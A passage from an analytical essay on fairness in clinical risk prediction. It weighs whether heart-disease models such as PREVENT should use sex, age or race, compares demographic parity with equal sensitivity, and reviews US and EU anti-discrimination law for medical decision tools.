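In *People are not coins*, Hertweck, Heitz and colleagues (2022) offer a better link between individual treatment and group fairness. They argue that if prediction inevitably fails to treat people as individuals, a group fairness rule can at least distribute the resulting harms and benefits proportionately. Their concern is the risk of misclassification, which supports comparing error rates between men and women more than equalizing how often the model flags them.

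### Treating social disadvantage as biology

Sex essentialism is the belief that fixed biological natures explain the differences between women and men. In *Sex in the medical machine*, Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues (2025) examined three attempts to model Alzheimer's disease separately in women and men. They argue that such models can hide scientific disagreement about sex differences, obscure social causes and reinforce a binary division. Even when developers intend only to predict, readers may conclude that biological sex is the cause.

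The same worry has some basis in heart disease, because the gap between the sexes in northern Sweden narrowed sharply after 1985. A model fitted that year would have presented the changing gap as fixed. Davis, Danielsen and Hsiao (2026) found in *The Extent Of Gender/Sex Variables Included In Clinical Algorithms Across Medical Specialties* that 112 of the 602 clinical tools on MDCalc used gender or sex. Fewer than half of those came with a written justification for including it, and developers had updated only five.

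The reply is that patients at high risk need treatment whatever the cause. Leaving sex out of the model doesn't address the social cause of their risk and may conceal it. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* describes the same dilemma for race, where including it may make inequities look unchangeable, but leaving it out makes biased data harder to correct.

Kotz (2025), in *Experts Propose New Framework for Evaluating Sex in Clinical Algorithms*, describes a proposal by the epidemiologist and lawyer Katherine Goodman and her colleagues. They consider using sex appropriate when risk differs mainly for biological reasons, but potentially unfair when the difference comes from stereotypes or biased treatment. They also ask whether using sex would penalize the group that the bias has already harmed.

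Asking whether a model's use penalizes women is more useful than asking whether a sex difference is biological or social. Suppose women die more often after heart surgery because hospitals operate on them too late. A model with sex as an input will then predict more deaths among women. Using that score to refuse surgery would penalize women for the earlier delays, while using it to assign closer follow-up would benefit them.

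### Redress for research centred on men

From 1977 to 1993, American drug regulators advised companies to leave most women who could become pregnant out of early trials. Some of the best-known heart studies also included no women. One of them, the Physicians' Health Study, gave aspirin or a placebo to 22,071 male doctors and found 44% fewer heart attacks among those on aspirin. For years, doctors used this result to advise women too. When researchers later tested a lower dose in nearly 40,000 women, it reduced strokes but made no clear difference to heart attacks, so the earlier result may not have applied to women.

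Women are still neglected in medicine. Sandle (2026), in *Women receive less active medical treatment than men*, reports on a review led by the University of St Andrews that found persistent differences in how women and men with comparable conditions are treated. The Patient Safety Commissioner for England also says, in *One size fits no one* (2026), that the evidence behind women's care has not adequately reflected their symptoms and outcomes.

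Corrective justice requires repairing a wrongful loss, and a supporter of parity can present equal flag rates as part of the repair. But if the number of prescriptions is fixed, men at 6% risk miss out on statins, even though they did not design the trials. A supporter can answer that affirmative action also disadvantages people who did nothing wrong, and that men as a group benefited from the research. However, affirmative action gives people jobs and university places that they want, whereas a statin is poor compensation for a woman who is unlikely to need it.

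Women were harmed mostly by a lack of medical knowledge about them and a lack of timely care, so new trials, better diagnostic thresholds and proper follow-up would address that harm more directly than flagging more women. Flagging more women also wouldn't close the gap in angiography that remained after diagnosis in the High-STEACS trial.

### The belief that heart disease is a man's illness

In one American experiment, doctors watched videos of actors describing the same symptoms of heart disease. They were less certain of the diagnosis for middle-aged women than for middle-aged men. A model that keeps giving women low scores might strengthen this habit. Doctors would order fewer tests for women and record fewer diagnoses, and the next model would learn from those records. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists this kind of feedback among four ways AI systems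 disadvantage women.

Paulus and Kent describe a similar loop in cancer screening. Affluent communities get more tests, so they have more recorded cases of thyroid and breast cancer. A model trained on those records may direct even more screening to them.

Unlike the argument from missed diagnoses, this one can hold even if the original score is right. A healthy woman's ten-year risk may really be 2%, but applying that figure to her when she arrives at an emergency department with chest pain would be a serious mistake.

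Still, raising her score to 5% would correct one false belief by creating another, and she could not give informed consent to a drug if the number she was given was false. The clinic could give her the accurate figure and her thirty-year risk, and remind its doctors that heart disease is the leading cause of death among American women. Researchers could also test whether the feared effect is real by running a video experiment in which only some of the doctors see a low score.

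### Is a flag a benefit or a burden?

Equal rates seem fair when everyone wants to be selected. Paulus and Kent call a prediction "polar" if one end of the scale is always better for the person. Credit scores are polar because borrowers always want a higher one. A patient deciding about a statin usually wants an accurate estimate, because one that is too high could be as unhelpful as one that is too low. Paulus and Kent argue that such decisions don't raise the question of fairness between competing claims, although biased data can still make the estimate less accurate for one group.

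| Decision | What a flag brings | Case for equal flag rates |
|---|---|---|
| Statin offer | A drug worth taking only above some level of risk | Weak |
| Invasive test, such as angiography | A possible diagnosis, with a small risk of bleeding, stroke or death | Weak for all patients, strong for patients with the same need |
| Scarce place in a prevention programme | Help that anyone would gain from | Stronger |

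A patient can refuse a statin, so being flagged gives her a choice that an unflagged patient may not have. If her insurer or doctor won't provide the drug below the threshold, a woman who wants it has reason to want a higher score. This supports letting patients near the threshold decide for themselves, as the American guidelines already do in the borderline band, but it doesn't support setting different thresholds for men and women.

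Performing angiography on men and women at equal rates across the whole population would expose many healthy women to its risks without benefit. But women with the same symptoms and test results as men have a strong claim to the same access. Among patients who clearly need the test, a lower rate for women than for men is evidence of unfair treatment.

The balance changes when places are scarce. Suppose an exercise programme has 900 places, prevents a quarter of heart attacks and harms nobody. As with the 900 statin prescriptions, choosing 450 people of each sex from the population of 2,000, instead of the 900 people at highest risk, prevents 1.5 fewer heart attacks over ten years. But this time the extra 150 women all gain something. Some people would accept the additional heart attacks in return for equal access. Others would object that each man who lost his place had three times the risk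 of the woman who got it.

Using sex as a predictor can help women even when treatment is scarce. *Investigating real world consequences of biases in commonly used clinical calculators* lists death after the denial of a liver transplant among the consequences that low scores can have. American hospitals rank transplant candidates with a score called MELD, which relies partly on creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Women tend to have less muscle, so their creatinine can look reassuring even when their kidneys are failing. The current version of MELD adds 1.33 points for female candidates, which corrects their place in the queue without requiring equal numbers of transplants for women and men.

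### Does age raise the same objection?

Hardly anyone proposes giving statins to equal shares of 40-year-olds and 75-year-olds, even though age predicts heart attacks much more strongly than sex does. Between the early forties and early nineties, the heart attack rate in Tromsø rose about 200-fold among women without diabetes and 28-fold among men without diabetes. The largest ratio between the sexes at any age was about 8. In the PREVENT example, being male had roughly the same effect as being five years older.

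If the essential wrong in discrimination were judging people by group averages, using age in a risk calculator would be at least as bad as using sex, so anyone who accepts age but objects to sex needs another reason. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) surveys several accounts of why discrimination is wrong. Some philosophers say it is wrong because it treats people as having less moral worth, others because it violates their dignity or freedom. Catharine MacKinnon emphasizes the subordination of social groups such as women, and Iyiola Solanke emphasizes stigma. The last two accounts offer a reason to scrutinize sex more closely than age, although old people face stigma too.

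The philosopher Norman Daniels suggested another difference between age and sex. Everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so a rule that favours one age group can still treat people equally over their whole lives. This usually isn't true of a rule that favours one sex. PREVENT is partly an exception, because a patient's sex mostly affects when they reach the threshold. Both patients in the example would eventually qualify for a statin, but the woman would wait about five years longer.

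A ten-year risk threshold can also disadvantage younger people. A 45-year-old with high cholesterol may have a low ten-year risk but much to gain from decades of treatment. The right response is to use a longer time horizon, which PREVENT provides, rather than to equalize flag rates by age. *Reconsidering the use of race, sex, and age in clinical algorithms* notes that age and sex have received far less scrutiny than race.

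### Which disagreements would better data settle?

Better evidence would settle some of these disputes, such as how many heart attacks doctors miss in women and whether low risk scores make doctors dismiss women's symptoms. Other disputes would continue even with perfect records. Paulus and Kent identify two competing aims in discrimination law: anticlassification, which opposes biased treatment of individuals, and antisubordination, which opposes lasting inequality between groups. A separate threshold for women is hard to reconcile with anticlassification but may serve antisubordination.

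Public opinion can inform such choices but doesn't settle them. In *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine*, 87.9% of 994 volunteers were comfortable with the use of race or ethnicity if a clinician explained it, but people may feel differently about the use of sex.

The table compares two alternatives to parity: better data, meaning more accurate records and more informative tests, and equal sensitivity.

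| Argument for parity | Would better data answer it? | Would equal sensitivity answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges women by a group average | Largely, because individual tests make sex less important | No, because it usually needs a threshold for each sex |
| The model treats social disadvantage as biology | Partly, if researchers measure the social causes | No |
| Medicine owes women redress | Yes for lost knowledge, no for past harm | Partly, by sharing missed cases more equally |
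| Low scores confirm that heart disease is a man's illness | Partly, by correcting scores that are too low | Partly, by flagging more women who will fall ill |
| Women deserve an equal share of scarce places | No | Partly, by giving women who will fall ill the same chance of a place |

Of the arguments for demographic parity, the claim to scarce places depends least on errors in the data, but even there equal sensitivity is a serious alternative. In the exercise programme, giving 450 places to each sex would also make sensitivity nearly equal, so the two rules happen to recommend almost the same allocation. They would recommend different allocations if the programme served a population where heart attacks were much rarer in women. Anyone who still wanted to give women half the places would then have to argue that the sexes deserve equal shares even when their needs differ greatly.

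## How do practitioners and regulators decide which attributes to constrain?

When the American Heart Association developed PREVENT, its experts kept the older models' separate equations for men and women but dropped the separate equations by race. They published their reasons for both choices, so PREVENT is a clear example of how practitioners decide how a heart-disease model should treat protected attributes.

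### Why PREVENT dropped race and kept sex

Khan, Coresh and colleagues ruled out race before fitting any model, as they explain in *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* (2023), the scientific statement that accompanied the equations. They view race as a social category that stands in for many different experiences. A doctor who sees it in an equation may mistake it for a biological cause and treat patients differently because of it. Including race may also suggest that racial gaps in heart disease can't be changed. Khan and colleagues attribute those gaps to racism and its effects on people's living conditions, which they would rather measure directly. Northwestern University's *New AHA equations predict heart disease risk younger and without using race* (2023) adds the moral reason that a person's race should not influence their diagnosis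 or treatment.

The statement contains much less about sex. Khan and colleagues note that age and sex are not modifiable but are key components of cardiovascular risk and important predictors.

The group judged sex and race by different standards. It accepted predictive value as enough reason to use sex, but excluded race without first asking whether it would improve the predictions. Some of the objections to race also apply to sex, including the risk that readers will mistake a social difference for a biological one. The best defence of treating them differently is that sex directly affects the body, for example through hormones and pregnancy, while racial categories are biologically crude and vary between national censuses.

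The American Heart Association also makes a practical argument in its FAQ that separate equations are unnecessary because PREVENT's predictions closely match observed risk in all racial and ethnic groups. So far this claim holds up fairly well. Khan and colleagues report a calibration slope of 1.11 for Black adults (interval 0.79 to 1.24), so observed risk rose slightly more steeply than predicted risk. But a slope near 1 doesn't prove that the estimates are right, because the slope would be exactly 1 even if every patient's real risk were two percentage points higher than predicted.

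Ghosh and colleagues tested removing race from the older equations, using an American cohort that deliberately recruited many Black participants. Ghosh told Healio (2023) that the team first simplified the four equations to the same form, then removed race and kept sex. The version without race ranked patients by risk about as well as the original.

The evidence on other groups is mixed. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, studied 361,778 primary-care patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic. PREVENT performed well in these groups, although their rates of cardiovascular disease differed. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (2026) also found that the equations performed well overall in 542,848 adults, but accuracy varied among the ethnic groups that American records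 combine as "Asian". The paper calls for models tailored to those groups.

Khan and colleagues warn that PREVENT may underestimate risk in South Asian patients. Ethnicity is no longer in the equation, but the Association lists South Asian ethnicity among the factors that raise risk, which doctors can weigh alongside the score.

### Kidney function and childbirth

PREVENT's developers chose to estimate kidney function with a 2021 equation that also leaves out race and keeps age and sex. The equation uses creatinine levels to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter. Its 2009 predecessor multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. If a white patient's estimate was 55, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test would get 64. Doctors generally regard a lasting estimate below 60 as kidney disease, so the Black patient might wait longer to see a specialist or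 join the transplant list. If PREVENT's developers had used the older equation, race would have indirectly affected predicted heart risk through the kidney estimate.

Sex makes a large difference in the 2021 equation. For a 65-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.1 mg/dL, the estimate is 56 for a woman and 74 for a man. As with MELD, ignoring women's smaller average muscle mass would make many women's kidneys look healthier than they are.

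The kidney-function equation without race still produces errors. Its developers compared it and the old equation with direct measurements of filtration. The old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size, in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. Underestimating kidney function tends to bring earlier referral, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug that the kidneys clear.

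Measuring a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, did more to solve the problem. Cystatin C also indicates kidney function, but it depends less on muscle than creatinine does. An equation that uses both substances, without race, is more accurate than the one based on creatinine alone, and its errors differ less between Black patients and others.

In 2021, researchers also removed race from a calculator that predicts whether a woman can safely give birth vaginally after a caesarean. Chakradeo and colleagues explain that the original predicted lower chances of success for Black and Hispanic women, probably because of differences in income, education and insurance. Doctors who relied on it steered more of these women towards another caesarean. A low score could therefore deny a woman an option she might have wanted, and the apparent reason was her race.

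### How the new statin guideline affected each group

Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, used national survey data on 24,199 adults aged 30 to 79 to estimate the combined effect of the March 2026 guideline's switch to PREVENT and its lower statin thresholds. They counted everyone who already took a statin or qualified for one, including people who qualified because of diabetes or another condition rather than their risk score.

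They used two thresholds. The stricter one is the ten-year risk at which the guideline firmly recommends a statin, which is 5% under PREVENT and 7.5% under the old equations. The looser one also includes people for whom a statin is only a reasonable option, such as those with a ten-year risk of 3%, or a thirty-year risk of 10% if they are under 60.

| Taking or recommended a statin | Stricter, old guideline | Stricter, new guideline | Looser, old guideline | Looser, new guideline |
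|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36.5% | 37.1% | 40.2% | 51.6% |
| Men | 49.9% | 45.8% | 55.9% | 67.6% |
| Women ÷ men | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Black adults | 47.7% | 43.5% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| White adults | 44.6% | 43.1% | 49.8% | 62.3% |

At the stricter threshold, the share of men flagged fell by 4.0 percentage points and the share of women flagged rose by 0.6. This moved the guideline from failing the four-fifths rule to narrowly passing it, although nobody was trying to equalize the rates. The guideline still fails at the looser threshold, so an auditor's verdict would depend on whether "a statin is reasonable" counts as a flag.

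At the stricter threshold, men lost recommendations and women gained few. Diao and colleagues explain this by saying that the old equations overestimated risk in men more than in women. If so, many of the men who lost a recommendation had never been at high enough risk to need one, and the change may not be levelling down, though it looks like it.

The figures for race show that equal rates are not necessarily a sign of fairness. At the stricter threshold, the rate for Black adults fell by 4.3 points, to almost exactly the rate for white adults. This result would pass a test of demographic parity, but it worries Diao and colleagues because Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than white Americans, and those who qualify for a statin are already less likely to take one. At the looser threshold, the rate for Black adults rose only half as much as the rate for white adults,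 and went from being the higher of the two to the lower.

Diao and colleagues think removing race is the likely cause. They agree that removing it addresses an important concern about fairness, but want doctors and researchers to monitor the effects. But their study did not isolate the effect of removing race, because PREVENT also uses newer data and different inputs. The study also has no information on who later had a heart attack, so it can't show whether the Black adults who lost a recommendation needed a statin. Researchers could answer that by calculating net benefit with and without race, as Coots and colleagues did for diabetes screening.

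### What developers report and what guidance requires

Published reasons like those for PREVENT are unusual. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 prominent papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated demographic parity or any other fairness measure.

Most of the developers used sex. Of the 17 cardiovascular papers about the general population, 5 had separate models for women and men, and 11 included sex as an ordinary input. Only 4 included race or ethnicity. Among all 23 cardiovascular papers, 6 (26%) had separate models by sex and none did by race.

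Rountree and colleagues found that, despite the lack of fairness measures, it was somewhat common for papers to report how well a model ranked risk in each sex or race, but rare for them to discuss what a difference meant for fairness. The review covers only highly cited papers from 2013 to 2023, so it can't show whether newer guidance has changed this practice.

Much of that guidance dates from 2024. TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for papers about clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report known health inequalities between groups, any steps they took to make the model fair, and the model's performance in important subgroups. Journals can require the checklist, but it doesn't specify a fairness measure or a pass mark, and researchers who did nothing about fairness can comply by saying so. Chakradeo and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they write that it has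 made reporting on fairness mandatory.

STANDING Together, an international project, published 29 recommendations about the data behind medical AI. The project asks people who compile datasets to document which groups are missing, how they recorded attributes such as sex, and what biases they know of, including biases in the diagnoses. It also asks developers to check how their models perform in the groups at risk of harm. Such documentation for the Cleveland dataset would have included a warning that a doctor had referred every patient.

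The GUIDE recommendations address whether to use race as a predictor. A panel of 14 experts agreed on 31 points after five rounds of discussion. They did not recommend always removing race or always keeping it. They agreed that race is a social construct and that a variable can help predict disease without causing it. They also distinguished models that inform a patient's own choice from models that ration care, because a more accurate estimate is easier to defend when the patient decides what to do with it. The panel wrote about race, but the distinction applies equally well to sex.

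Chakradeo and colleagues worked with three clinicians and three patients to write questions that doctors can ask about any algorithm, such as who developed it, whom it is for and what could go wrong if a hospital adopts it. One clinician answered them about the growth charts that Danish doctors use for unborn babies. The charts come from Scandinavian data, so doctors may classify healthy babies of Southeast Asian descent as too small and order unnecessary tests. Doctors can find this problem without a fairness formula by asking whose data the charts are based on.

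### American law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". According to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, the term includes equations and calculators as well as AI, so it covers PREVENT. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that the duties fall on those who use the tools, such as hospitals, doctors and insurers. A university that publishes a risk equation but doesn't use it to treat patients has no duty under this provision.

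The regulation has three parts. The first is a general ban on discriminating through the use of these tools. The other two, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), have applied since May 2025. They require a hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected attribute, and then to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one.

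A hospital that uses PREVENT has to include it on its list because sex and age are inputs. The hospital doesn't have to remove these inputs or equalize flag rates. A reasonable response would be to check that PREVENT is calibrated for the hospital's own female and male patients and to record why sex is an input.

Because the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, a hospital need not list a model that omits sex as an input but infers it from height and kidney function, even if the model works badly for women. The general ban still applies to that model, but a hospital that checks only the tools on its list might never notice the problem.

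In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected sections, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says it will keep enforcing them, including the remaining protections for sex. The decision matters for transgender patients, whose risk may fit neither PREVENT equation well, because HHS will no longer investigate complaints that rely on the gender-identity provisions.

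In July 2026, HHS (2026) also changed its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, a separate law about race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the old regulations prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. HHS removed the prohibition on discriminatory effects, following an executive order for agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The EEOC's plan to withdraw its part of the four-fifths rule fits the same policy.

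Title VI doesn't cover sex, so the change has no direct effect on how a heart model treats women. It makes a complaint about race harder if the only evidence is that a tool disadvantages one racial group. Courts have disagreed about whether unequal effects alone can violate Section 1557. Either way, a gap in flag rates between men and women is not enough to make a heart model illegal.

### European law

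The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale, or a safety component of one. European device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act may not cover a fixed, published equation such as SCORE2, because an AI system, as the Act defines it, must infer how to produce its outputs.

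Unlike the American regulation, the Act places most of its duties on developers. They must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must adequately represent the intended patients. Where appropriate, the instructions must report how well the system performs for particular groups. None of these duties requires demographic parity. Forcing a heart model to flag men and women at equal rates could make it less accurate, which the Act also requires developers to avoid.

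European privacy law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, so a developer may be unable to check whether a model works equally well for each ethnic group. The Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if no other method would work and they follow strict safeguards. Data on sex does not have this special protection, so it is easier to audit a model by sex.

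The Act's 2024 text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime and relying more on device law. A developer who prepares for August 2027 will be ready for either date.

### Why insurance and credit have stricter rules

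Sex predicts car accidents and length of life, but European insurers can't use it to set an individual's premium. A 2004 directive on equal treatment had let countries make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exception, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 2012. The court ruled this way because a permanent exception contradicted the directive's goal of equal premiums for women and men, and it did not find that the statistics were wrong.

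European lawmakers accepted sex as a basis for medical treatment in the same directive in which they rejected it as a basis for prices. According to the preamble, differences in healthcare that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination, because the two sexes are not in comparable situations.

American law makes a similar distinction. The Affordable Care Act stops insurers in the individual and small-group markets from charging women and men different premiums, but lets them vary premiums by age, tobacco use and area. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, even if sex would help them predict who will repay. Its regulations let lenders use age in a statistically sound credit score if they don't count old age against an applicant. Lenders usually can't ask for an applicant's sex, which makes it hard for them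 to audit their own models. The exception is home loans, where regulators use the answers to look for discrimination.

These bans do less harm than a similar ban would in medicine because insurance mostly moves money between people. Suppose an insurer covers the invented population of 2,000 and pays out €20,000 for each heart attack. With 56 heart attacks among 1,000 men and 35 among 1,000 women, the break-even premium is €1,120 for a man and €700 for a woman. If the law requires a single premium, everyone pays €910. Each woman pays €210 more and each man €210 less, so the insurer collects the same total. Some women may decide the policy is no longer worth buying, but nobody gets the wrong treatment, whereas some patients would if a clinic averaged the two sexes' risks.

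The purpose of the estimate also differs. A doctor wants an accurate prediction to help the patient, while an insurer or lender wants one to protect its own money, and charges customers with bad scores more or turns them down. The same PREVENT score could serve either purpose, so it makes sense to ask what a score is for before deciding whether it should include sex. A life insurer that used PREVENT to set premiums would need a different justification for including sex than a clinic would.

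### Five questions about an attribute

The decisions on PREVENT and kidney function, the guidance and the law all involve largely the same questions. Developers ask whether an attribute could plausibly contribute to the disease, and whether it still adds information once the model includes the causes they can measure. They should also ask whether the recorded outcomes are reliable for each group, who benefits from being flagged, and whether they could measure something more direct.

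The choice of what a model predicts can matter more than the choice of its inputs. Chakradeo and colleagues describe an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm selected too few of them. The developers fixed the problem by changing what the model predicted. Adding or removing race as an input would not have addressed the cause.

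The table applies the questions to a model like PREVENT, which informs decisions about statins.

| Question | Sex | Age | Race | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a plausible causal route? | Yes, biological and social | Yes, plaques grow over decades | Yes, through racism and living conditions; a biological route is disputed | Yes, through income, diet, pollution and access to care |
| Does it add information beyond measured causes? | Yes | Yes, more than any other input | Disputed | Some, but how much is disputed |
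| Are the recorded outcomes reliable? | Partly; doctors miss more heart attacks in women | Less so in the very old | Disputed; access to care is unequal | Less so where care is scarce |
| Who gains from a flag? | Patients whose risk is high enough | The same | The same, but whether using race helps Black patients is disputed | The same, if they can get the care |
| Is a more direct measure available? | Partly, such as a calcium scan | Partly, such as a calcium scan | Partly; measures of discrimination are poor | Often, such as the patient's own income |

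Sex and age have the strongest case for inclusion. The main weakness in the case for sex is the reliability of the records, which would not improve if sex were removed from the inputs. A calcium scan could make both less important, but scanning every adult would be expensive and involve some radiation, while age and sex cost nothing to record.

The dispute over race is partly about facts and partly about values. If PREVENT predicts equally well for Black and white patients, leaving race out does little harm and avoids treating a social category as biology. If it underestimates Black patients' risk, some of the people the omission was meant to protect will miss a drug they need. Khan and colleagues recognized this danger and called for monitoring. Someone who believes that race should never influence treatment could accept some loss of accuracy, but should say how much.

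Postcode is the least settled of the four. Britain's QRISK score includes a measure of deprivation based on the patient's postcode. SCORE2 has no such measure, and Chakradeo and colleagues cite Dutch studies in which it performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status. But deprivation is measured for the whole area, so a wealthy person in a poor district gets a score that is too high. In American cities, where neighbourhoods are often racially segregated, using postcode can also reintroduce much of the information that developers removed when they dropped race.

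PREVENT's developers compromised by making neighborhood deprivation an optional input. If a doctor enters the patient's ZIP code, the calculator uses a version of the equations that accounts for deprivation in that area. Two clinics can therefore calculate different risks for the same patient if only one enters the ZIP code.
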